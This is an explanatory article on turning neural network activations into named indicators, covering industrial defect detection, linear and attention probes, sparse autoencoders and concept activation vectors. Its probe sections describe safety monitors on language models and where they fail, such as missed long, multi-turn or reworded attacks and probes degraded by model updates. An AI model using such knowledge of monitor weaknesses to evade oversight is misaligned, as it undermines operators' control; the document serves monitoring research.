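# Turning the hidden activations of neural networks into labelled indicators for diagnosis

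## What hidden activations are and how they become an indicator

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a minute of sensor data, into an output, such as "defective", by computing thousands of intermediate numbers called hidden activations. Training determines what each number stands for, and people mostly can't interpret the result. Several families of methods try to make it readable by computing a few quantities from the activations and giving each a name, such as "glare on the metal" or "outer-ring damage". These named quantities are called indicators. Maintenance engineers want them because an alarm is easier to act on when it comes with a reason. Researchers who study AI systems want them to check what a network represents without relying on its outputs alone.

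### Layers and activations

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The first list is the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, and the last is the answer. The lists in between are called "hidden" only because an ordinary user never sees them. Each number in a hidden list is the output of one neuron. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined piece by piece, a neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by its own weights, adds the products, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. If the incoming numbers are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and the weights are 1, 2 and −1, the total is 0.2 + 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is the neuron's activation for that input.

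Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the final outputs are mostly right. After that the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change from one photograph to the next. The activations of a layer with *d* neurons form a vector, or a point in a *d*-dimensional space commonly called activation space (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). Most methods for building indicators measure where in that space a point lies.

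A network can produce a long list of activations for a single image. In *Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability*, De Santis, Leo and Brambilla (2026) ran photographs of manufactured goods through DINOv3, a large image network that others had already trained. In one of their set-ups, the images measure 256 by 256 pixels. After some averaging, a single layer produces an 8 by 8 grid with 1,024 numbers at each position, or 65,536 activations per image.

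### Why a single neuron is a poor indicator

The simplest indicator for "dent" would be a single neuron that detects dents, but while some neurons detect one concept, others respond to several unrelated ones. *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars, and its weights show that it combines evidence of wheels low in its field of view with evidence of car windows above them. Another neuron in the same network responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images built to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it is not responding to a subtle theme that they share. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes another that responds strongly to both donuts and carrots, although a different neuron in the study responds only to airplanes and airports.

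In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) tried to measure how far a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. For each neuron, they collected the 50 image patches that excited it most, grouped them by meaning and scored how distinct the groups were. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, neurons in the last block of layers scored well above those in the block before. The score multiplies three parts, one of which probably contributes little because its chance baseline comes from rotating all the data points together, which leaves the distances between them unchanged. The trend with depth therefore depends mainly on the other two parts, which compare the groups with class labels and with text descriptions.

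The best-known explanation for why neurons share meanings is superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so some neurons must represent several. Sharing causes little confusion as long as the properties seldom occur together. One layer after InceptionV1's car neuron, the car signal is spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs, but few pictures contain both, so later layers can still recover which one was there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that neurons can also share meanings when the properties are perfectly separate but don't line up with individual neurons. For example, a dent might raise two neurons by 1 each, while glare raises the first by 1 and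 lowers the second by 1. The first neuron then responds equally to both, but the sum of the two neurons responds only to dents, and their difference only to glare.

Under either explanation, the first remedy is to read a weighted combination of many neurons, which amounts to a direction in activation space. This approach assumes that concepts correspond to straight directions, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation with known counterexamples.

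### From a thousand numbers to three readings

Suppose a camera photographs metal cans on a production line, and the inspector wants separate readings for glare, dents and scratches on each can. The figures are invented, but the procedure follows that of published detectors.

The first step is to choose a layer. *Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) introduced PatchCore, a defect detector on which De Santis and colleagues build. PatchCore uses layers from the middle of the network because much of the information about where things are in the image is lost by the last layer. The last layer's activations also lean towards the categories of the network's original training task, sorting everyday photographs, which has little to do with detecting dents. This is not a fixed rule, since De Santis and colleagues, using a newer network, combined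 a layer from halfway up with the last one.

The picture of the can is now represented by 1,024 numbers at each of 64 positions. The next step, pooling, merges positions. Averaging over the whole picture would leave a single list of 1,024 numbers, but a scratch that shows at only one position would then count for just a sixty-fourth of the result. Roth and colleagues therefore average only over a small neighbourhood around each position, so that every position keeps its own list, and they take the score for the whole image from its most abnormal patch. With sensor data, one merges over time instead, for instance over a window of a few minutes. With text, one can average over the words or keep only the activations at the last word. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 113-task comparison that used the last word.

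Then comes the compression proper. In the simplest version each reading is a weighted sum,

reading = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₂₄*h*₁₀₂₄ + *b*,

where the *h*'s are the activations at one position, the *w*'s are weights and *b* is a constant. This is nearly the arithmetic of a neuron. An indicator of this kind is in effect one extra neuron attached to the side of the network, with the difference that a person can put a name to it. Three readings need three such sets of weights, and the methods differ chiefly in where the weights come from. A probe learns them from labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder learns a stock of directions without labels and describes each activation vector with a handful of them; De Santis and colleagues used 64 directions per product type and at most four at any one position.

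An indicator's name can be chosen before or after its weights, and Peng and colleagues base their whole argument on this distinction. An inspector who has photographs of cans already marked "dented" starts with that name. Without such labels, the weights come first, and a person or a language model then looks at the pictures with the highest readings and proposes a name. De Santis and colleagues named one of their readings on cans "localized glossy glare or specular highlight" this way, and they treat such names as hypotheses.

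A glare reading of 7.1 has to be compared with readings from normal cans before it can be interpreted. Suppose that only ten of 1,000 good cans had a glare reading above 5. A threshold of 5 is then the 99th percentile of normal, and a can with glare at 7.1, dent at 0.2 and scratch at 0.4 is flagged only for glare, provided the other two readings are within their own normal ranges. PatchCore instead stores patches from normal images and measures the distance from a new patch to the nearest stored one. De Santis and colleagues make the comparison at the start. They subtract the nearest normal patch and compress only the difference, so their readings describe what is unusual about a can and leave out most of what all cans have in common.

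### Latent vectors and heatmaps

Two other kinds of output are easy to mistake for named readings. One is the latent vector of an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *LSTM vs. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps*, compressed 51 sensor channels to eight numbers, in one version for each minute and in another for each five-minute window. They trained only on healthy data, so the network rebuilds healthy data well and faulty data badly, and they set the alarm at a percentile of the rebuilding error on the healthy records. Healthy and faulty minutes fall in visibly different regions in a plot of the eight numbers. But none of the eight has a name, so an engineer who sees the alarm learns that the pump is behaving oddly but can't tell from the latent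 vector whether to look at a bearing or at the oil.

A heatmap is easy to read, but it shows only a location. Some heatmaps colour each region of an image by how far it departs from normal. Others, called saliency maps, colour each pixel by how strongly the output depends on it. Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that location alone is sometimes not enough to understand an anomaly. A bright spot on the heatmap of a hazelnut could be a hole or a smear of ink, so their system shows the heatmap beside a ranked list of concepts, such as "hole" and "visible ink". Saliency maps can also be weak evidence about the network itself, as Barez and colleagues cite work in which some of them proved insensitive to the network's weights.

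### Two meanings of "fault"

Sánchez and colleagues use "fault" to mean a breakdown in the pump, which maintenance staff had logged with a start time and a duration, while somebody debugging a network uses it to mean a mistake by the network. Either can cause an alarm, and De Santis and colleagues give an example of each. In photographs of piled bags, removing the contribution of a reading named "upside-down (flipped) packet label" from the activations cut the anomaly score of a defective image by about 42%. The detector was reacting to a real defect. In photographs of cans, removing the glare reading cut the score of a good can by about 29%, because the detector was reacting to the light. Both examples were selected and have effects much larger than the average, but they show why the distinction matters in a factory, where the bag should be taken off the line but the can should stay on it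 and somebody should attend to the lamp or the detector. An anomaly score alone cannot separate the two cases, whereas a reading named "glare" at least points to the second.

### Counting ranked pairs

The usual measure of how well a score separates two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, explains it as the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three dented cans get dent readings of 9, 7 and 4, and four good cans get 8, 5, 3 and 1. The can at 9 outranks all four good cans, the can at 7 outranks three and the can at 4 outranks two, so nine of the twelve possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. When De Santis and colleagues used the names of the readings to decide which to suppress and which to amplify, the average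 AUROC over 40 product categories rose from 0.8724 to 0.8857, or about 13 more correctly ordered pairs in every thousand.

AUROC does not account for how rare positive cases are. If a score ranks one dented can above 990 of 1,000 good ones, its AUROC is 0.99, but an inspector working down the list still opens ten good cans before reaching the dented one. For this reason, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, a study of hospital data, also reports a measure focused on the top of the ranking. Rarity also affects the share of alarms that are genuine. Sánchez and colleagues report that about 93% of their alarms were genuine, but 42% of the minutes in their test set were faulty. Faulty minutes make up nearer 7% of their whole log, and at the same error rates roughly four in ten alarms would be false.

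### Three questions to put to an indicator

A reading may track something other than its label. If the dented cans in the training photographs happened to lie under a different lamp from the undented ones, the "dent" reading might measure the lighting, and its AUROC on further photographs from the same session would still be excellent.

A reading may reflect information that the network doesn't use, because activations can contain information that doesn't affect the output. Shi and colleagues note that a feature may be easy to describe in words and still play no part in what the network does. They grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the computation. A successful probe supports a claim near the bottom of this scale, whereas claims near the top require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

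The set of readings may be incomplete. The readings for glare, dent and scratch may all be accurate while the alarm comes from a missing lid, for which there is no reading. This is a practical worry even with far more than three readings. De Santis and colleagues found that the detector ranked images almost as well from the part of the signal that their 64 directions had failed to capture as from the whole signal. If all the named readings on a can are normal and the detector still raises an alarm, the can may well have a defect that nobody has named.

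## Probes: classifiers trained on activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a network's activations. To build one that detects dents, an inspector runs photographs already marked "dented" or "undented" through the network, records the activations and uses a standard statistical method to find the classifier's weights. The network itself stays frozen, so probing doesn't alter it. Probing originates with Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network.

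Alain and Bengio attached probes to 16 successive points in ResNet-50 and trained each to predict the category of a photograph. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 88% after the third block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The layers receive no information about the photograph beyond the pixels, so the error falls because they rearrange that information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe's accuracy measures how well a weighted sum can predict the category at that point, but not how much training contributed. In a small network for handwritten digits, random weights cut the probes' error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained.

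### Making a probe

The commonest probe is a logistic regression, which turns the weighted sum of activations into a number between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(*w*·*a* + *b*), where sigmoid(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *a* is the activation vector, *w* is the vector of weights, and *b* is the constant in the weighted sum. Suppose a layer has three neurons and outputs *a* = (2, −1, 0.5) for some input. With *w* = (0.6, −0.8, 0) and *b* = −1, the sum is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 − 1 = 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73. The third weight is zero, so the third activation does not affect the score.

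Fitting means adjusting the weights until the scores agree with the labels. If this input's label is "yes", the score should be 1, so it is 0.27 too low. For each weight, a common procedure multiplies this shortfall by the matching activation and adds a small multiple of the result to the weight. With a multiple of 0.1, the weights become roughly (0.65, −0.83, 0.01), *b* becomes −0.97, and the score for the same input rises to 0.76. The computer repeats this over all the examples. The procedure can't get stuck at a poor solution, because the problem is convex, but the probe can fit chance patterns in the sample when there are thousands of activations and only a few hundred examples. Penalising large weights reduces this risk.

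The choice of examples matters more than how the probe is fitted. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. For example, one safe prompt is about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. For each prompt, Tsatsos recorded the activations after one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes). He then rescaled each activation to a common spread and fitted a logistic regression. To test it, he held out one type of safe prompt at a time, along with its unsafe counterpart, and chose the layer using only the remaining types.

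The probe then needs a threshold. Scores are often miscalibrated, so a score of 0.73 may not mean a 73% probability, and a false alarm does a different amount of harm from a miss. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. They set the threshold on one dataset and measured the errors on another.

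Probes often perform worse on data from another source. On XSTest, Tsatsos's probes beat a classifier that used only the text of the prompt by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On 2,474 prompts from other collections, the margin was between 0.03 and 0.20, depending on the model, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign. The probes were therefore partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier case in which probes for the truth of statements failed on negated sentences. Performance can be poor even when both the training and test data are mathematics problems. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an ordinary probe trained on one set of problems reached an AUROC of only 0.63 on another, with the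 model unchanged.

### From token scores to one score

A language model produces an activation vector for every token, so a probe can give a long conversation thousands of scores. The simplest way to combine them is to take the mean. Suppose each token of a 20-token harmful passage scores 4 before the sigmoid, every other token scores −1, and an alarm sounds when the mean is above 0. If the passage appears in a 60-token message, the mean is 0.67 and the alarm sounds, but in a 6,000-token message the mean is −0.98 and it does not.

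Taking the maximum solves that problem, since the highest score is 4 in either message, but it makes false alarms more likely in longer texts. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a harmless 60-token message has a 0.06% chance of triggering a false alarm. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine such tokens and will almost certainly trigger a false alarm.

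Attention pooling learns which tokens to count. It has two sets of weights, *v* for the score of a token and *q* for its importance:

score = Σⱼ αⱼ (*v*·*a*ⱼ), where αⱼ = exp(*q*·*a*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*q*·*a*ₖ).

Two tokens with importance 2 and 0 have shares α of 0.88 and 0.12, so if their scores are 3 and −1, the combined score is about 2.5. Because the shares always add up to 1, a long input can still dilute a signal. A token of importance 8 has about 3,000 times the share of a token of importance 0, but ten such tokens among 900,000 of importance 0 have a joint share of only about 3%.

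Several recent designs average scores over short stretches first, which keeps one odd token from setting off the alarm and a long harmless remainder from hiding a harmful passage. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time during training. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) also averaged the eight highest-scoring stretches, to address false alarms on legitimate scientific conversations that share many technical terms with dangerous ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, their probe caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than a strong earlier design.

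No way of pooling activations across tokens is best for every concept. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that using only the last token worked consistently badly, whereas Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that it worked much better than taking a mean over tokens. The two studies probed different models for different properties. Whether a conversation is high-stakes can depend on details anywhere in it, while Tillman and Mossing suspect that the verdict of a film review is mostly present in the activations at its last token. Probes can also do worse when they are used differently from how they were trained. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) took directions fitted at the last token, applied them to every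 token and kept the maximum score. AUROC fell in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10.

### Flagging high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to flag conversations in which a language model's answer could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. Real labelled examples are scarce, so they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write about 8,000 examples in four languages and several tones and lengths. The probes used activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights.

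All six test sets came from other sources and contained chatbot conversations with harmful requests, dialogues where a model uses software tools, doctors' reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social-media posts about mental health, and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4o labelled these too, so it is unclear whether the probes learned to detect text that is high-stakes or text that GPT-4o would call high-stakes. In a manual check, though, people agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time.

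The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B itself to classify each conversation gave 0.929, which is only slightly higher. The gap was wider when only 1% of harmless conversations could be flagged, with the best probe catching 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor catching 55%. Half of each test set was high-stakes. If only one conversation in 100 were high-stakes, about 30% of the probe's alarms at this setting would be correct, so the probe is best used as a first filter before a slower, more accurate check.

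Single words caused some of the false alarms. The probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and stopped flagging it once the researchers deleted "emergency". This probably came from the training data, where "emergency" was among the words that most strongly predicted high stakes, and a classifier that only counted words labelled 88.9% of the examples correctly. The researchers had removed the worst examples of this kind, but some evidently remained. Even so, the probe did much better on the six test sets than a classifier based on word statistics, so it had learned more than vocabulary. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used improved it, and with more of them it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B.

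### What a probe costs

The attention probe needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and one with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion. These figures assume that the probed model is already processing the conversation to answer it, so producing the activations takes no extra computation. Using a probe on text that the model wouldn't otherwise process would also require a full run of the model.

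Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained a probe on the activations of every layer, because accuracy dropped when they used fewer layers. They estimate that such a probe on a mid-sized open model needs 377,000 operations per token, about 20,000 times fewer than a small separate model. Their system runs the probe on every exchange, sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, and then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ended on January 1, 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it received. Used alone, the probe would have raised false alarms on all of these or needed a far stricter threshold. The complete system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run a single large classifier on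 everything.

### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the probes on about 3,200 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and deliberately disguised requests. The probe designs differed most in performance on the long harmless prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens and were mostly computer code.

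| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear probe) | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Highest ten-token window, with attention inside it | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts as well | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |

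The mean and the maximum fail in opposite directions, as expected from how each is calculated. The first row may somewhat understate how well linear probes can perform. On a group of public datasets, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe reached a median AUROC of 0.814, while an earlier logistic regression had reached 0.944. They attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. But poor training can't fully explain the first row, since the attention probe did very well on those datasets and still missed most of the long attacks.

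Training on long prompts solved the problem but took 22 times the resources, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The ten-token window did nearly as well without any long training examples, and Kramár and colleagues chose it for their further experiments. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests a program, to try about 2,500 designs. The best did about as well as the window.

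For comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a suitable prompt had a weighted error of 2.0%. Combining the selected probe with Flash worked better than using either alone when the probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% of queries to Flash, although the margins of error are wide. The work informed the probes that Google has since put into the public versions of Gemini. Other changes of input remained largely unsolved. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, compared with 14% for Flash, and 42% of attacks that a language model had reworded to test the probe, compared with 21% for Flash.

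### Asking the model first, or probing features

Pooling uses the activations a conversation has already produced. Tillman and Mossing, at OpenAI, tried to produce better ones by adding a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contained violence. They probed a version of GPT-4o at the last token, just before it would have answered. They hypothesize that the question makes the model gather the relevant information at that token.

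They compared this prompted probe with an ordinary one and with the model's own yes-or-no answer on four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. The prompted probe needed the fewest labelled examples. It also performed well when trained on English passages and tested on other languages. With enough examples, all the probes could outperform the model's own answer, most clearly in detecting wrong factual answers. However, Tillman and Mossing did little to refine the question's wording and didn't let the model reason before answering, so the comparison probably overstates the probes' advantage. Prompted probes also save less computation than ordinary ones, because the extra question requires the model to process the passage again.

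Their other approach keeps that advantage once someone has trained a sparse autoencoder. Theirs had about 512,000 features, of which 64 were active at a typical token. They took each feature's highest value in the passage, selected the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and fitted a logistic regression to those. With plenty of labelled data, this did about as well as the prompted probe. Combining the two didn't improve results substantially, and the feature-based probe transferred less well from English to other languages.

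Taking the maximum was essential for features but made the probe worse with raw activations. This may be because a feature tends to stand for one thing, so its peak shows that the thing occurred somewhere in the passage, while the peak of a neuron with several meanings could come from any of them. With the most training data, ten features were enough for a competitive harassment probe. This helps diagnosis because a person can inspect and try to name ten features far more easily than several thousand weights.

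A dedicated classifier may do as well as or better than either approach. Tillman and Mossing informally observed that a much smaller model, trained specifically for moderation on a larger dataset, matched or slightly outperformed their best probes for harassment and violence.

### How many examples a probe needs

In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 machine-written conversations. Probes that detect high-stakes situations showed no noticeable improvement beyond 110 to 170 examples. Probes that detect whether a reply follows the user's instructions needed at least 350, and some were still improving at 590.

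For both concepts, about ten examples of one kind of conversation were enough for half of the possible improvement on that kind. The concepts differ in how well a probe trained on one kind works on the others. A high-stakes probe trained on a single kind reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the remaining kinds. A probe for following instructions reached 0.80, presumably because an unjustified refusal has little in common with a reply that contradicts a document the user supplied. Somebody building a probe can measure this transfer before collecting more data. If it is high, more examples of almost any kind will do, but if it is low, the training set has to include every kind the probe is meant to catch.

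### When the monitored model changes

A probe is trained on one version of one network, and companies update their models often. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, changed the models and applied the old probes to the new activations. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, did almost no harm, with about 2% of cases losing 0.05 AUROC or more. That share was 43% after a common light form of further training, and 54% when that training started from a quantized model.

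Tsatsos found much less damage from what look like heavier changes. He applied his probes, unaltered, to chat and reasoning models built from the original ones. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A 30-degree rotation alone should preserve cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation between the two groups along the old direction. In the reasoning models, the probes retained 88% to 98%, slightly more than the rotation alone would leave. Across all the successors, AUROC on XSTest changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

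The choice of concept explains part of the disagreement. Duan's most durable probe, which was also trained on XSTest, had a large drop in only 8% of cases, compared with 57% for the personal information probe. Tsatsos's result also held on his second set of prompts, but it covers only one concept, so it doesn't show that other probes would survive the same changes.

In Duan's experiments, the information had usually moved within the activations rather than disappeared, since new probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Realigning the updated model's activations with the old ones required no labels and repaired all 111 damaged cases on which Duan tested repairs. Operators still have to discover that a probe needs repair, so Duan recommends retesting probes by default after any fine-tuning.

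## Concept directions and how sensitive a prediction is to them

A probe can show that a layer's activations contain information about dents. An inspector investigating an alarm also wants to know whether that information affects the prediction, for instance whether a deeper dent would raise the network's score for "defective". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to test this. It represents a concept by a direction in activation space, called a concept activation vector (CAV). The method, testing with CAVs (TCAV), calculates how a prediction would change if the activations moved in that direction.

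### From example pictures to a direction

The analyst collects pictures that show the concept and pictures that don't, with the second set often chosen at random. The pictures can come from outside the network's training data, and the concept doesn't have to be one of the network's output categories. Kim and colleagues sometimes used only 30 pictures per concept, taken from an image search engine. The analyst then trains a linear probe to separate the two sets using the network's activations at one layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the probe's weight vector, usually scaled to a length of 1, and it points towards the concept examples.

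Several later methods skip the classifier and subtract one average from another. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose average activations are (4, 5) for dented cans and (1, 1) for undented ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). *ConEx* (2026), which finds its concepts automatically, calculates CAVs this way. *FastCAV* (2025) is up to 63.6 times faster than training a classifier. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives a form of FastCAV that subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. This produces the same direction as subtracting one group's average from the other's, because the overall average lies on the line between them.

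A classifier and a difference of averages can give different directions, though. Suppose the first neuron's activation is the depth of the dent plus the brightness of the lamp, and the second neuron's is the brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first to cancel out the lamp, so its direction is proportional to (1, −1). A dent raises only the first neuron's activation, so the difference of averages is proportional to (1, 0). The classifier's direction is better for detecting dents, but the difference of averages is better for predicting how a dent would affect the network, because a step along (1, −1) combines the effects of a deeper dent and a dimmer lamp.

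### Concept score and sensitivity

One of the two readings a CAV gives for an input is the concept score, the weighted sum *v*·*a*, which measures how far the activation vector *a* lies along the CAV's direction *v*. If a can has activations (3, 4) and the CAV is (0.6, 0.8), the score is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5.0. This can looks dented because its score is closer to the average for dented cans (6.4) than to the average for undented ones (1.4).

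Kim and colleagues checked their CAVs by sorting pictures with a version of this score that ignores the length of the activation vector. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, possibly because the example photographs of CEOs included suits. Sorting can therefore show that a CAV has captured something other than its intended concept.

The sensitivity measures how fast a class score would change if the activations moved in the concept's direction. If *h* is the function by which the remaining layers turn activations into the score for one class, then

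sensitivity = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = ∇*h*(*a*)·*v*,

where ∇*h*(*a*), the gradient, lists how fast the class score rises with each activation. Suppose that, for this can, the "defective" score rises by 2 per unit of the first neuron and falls by 1 per unit of the second. The sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a step of 0.1 towards "dent" would raise the score by about 0.04.

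If the rates were 4 and −3, the sensitivity would be zero, although the concept score would still be 5.0. The activations would indicate a dent, but making it slightly deeper would not change the "defective" score. Conversely, an undented can may have a high sensitivity because adding a dent would raise its "defective" score, so a high sensitivity alone doesn't show that a dent caused the alarm.

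### The TCAV score and its significance test

Kim and colleagues summarise a class by its TCAV score, the share of its inputs with positive sensitivity to a concept. If 80 of 100 defective cans have positive sensitivity to "dent", the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that moving towards the concept almost always raises the class score, a score near 0 means that it almost never does, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

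Even a random set of pictures yields a CAV, so a high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random counterexamples each time, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs significantly from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" had a high score for zebras but failed this test.

Passing the test doesn't show much. If the scores from 500 runs have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.53 is enough to pass. Every run also uses the same concept pictures, so if every dented can was photographed under the same lamp, all 500 CAVs may partly represent the lamp. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) used a stricter version in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, a study of a network that detects abnormal brain recordings. They resampled the concept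 examples too, 100 times, and checked whether the scores were consistently higher than those of control concepts. But resampling can't remove a flaw that all the available examples share.

The meaning of the score also depends on the layer. In *E-TCAV*, Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) prove that if the layers after the chosen one only compute weighted sums, the gradient is the same for every input, so a single CAV has a score of exactly 0 or 1. An average of 0.8 over ten runs then means that eight of the ten CAVs pointed in a direction that raises the class score. It does not measure the share of inputs. This situation is common because many image classifiers end with an average over positions followed by a weighted sum. Aslam and colleagues use it to save computation by replacing a calculation for every input with a single multiplication.

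### Tests with known answers

Kim and colleagues first applied TCAV to two widely used image classifiers. They found expected associations, such as red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, and an unwelcome one between "female" and aprons. But plausible results are weak evidence that TCAV works, since nobody knows for certain what these networks rely on.

They therefore took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption on each, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. To see which networks depended on the captions, they tested all four on photographs without captions. The networks still recognised cabs well, but their accuracy on cucumbers depended on how unreliable the training captions had been. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern.

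Saliency maps did much worse on the same networks. Fifty people looked at maps from two of the networks and judged whether each network relied more on the picture or the caption. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

TCAV might help with diagnosis, as in Kim and colleagues' study of a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 4, the TCAV scores agreed with the signs doctors use. For grade 1, the network was also sensitive to a type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often misgraded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give less weight to aneurysms at grade 1. The sensitivity to aneurysms could explain the error, but the researchers did not test whether reducing it improved the grading. TCAV is still mainly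 a research tool in the neighbouring field of computational pathology, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026).

### Measuring size as well as sign

The TCAV score counts a sensitivity of 0.001 as much as one of 10. The score is therefore unstable when many sensitivities are close to zero, because a slightly different set of examples can reverse their signs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that the same analysis may give a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another.

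Schnoor and colleagues replace each yes-or-no vote with a graded one. They estimate how much an input's sensitivity would vary with the choice of examples and convert the result into a probability that the true sensitivity is positive. With a standard deviation of 0.2, a sensitivity of 0.4 counts as 0.98 and one of 0.02 as 0.54, whereas TCAV would count both as 1. They also advise calculating one CAV from all the examples instead of dividing them among many less accurate CAVs. A tiny sensitivity still counts almost fully if the estimate is precise enough, so their score measures confidence in the sign of the sensitivity rather than the concept's importance.

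*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much a concept contributes to a particular prediction. The method sets all the activations of a layer to zero, raises them in small steps to their values for the picture, and adds up how much each activation contributes to the class score at each step. This technique, called integrated gradients, gives contributions that sum to the total change in the score. The method keeps only the positive contributions and rescales them to add up to 1 for the class whose score rises most.

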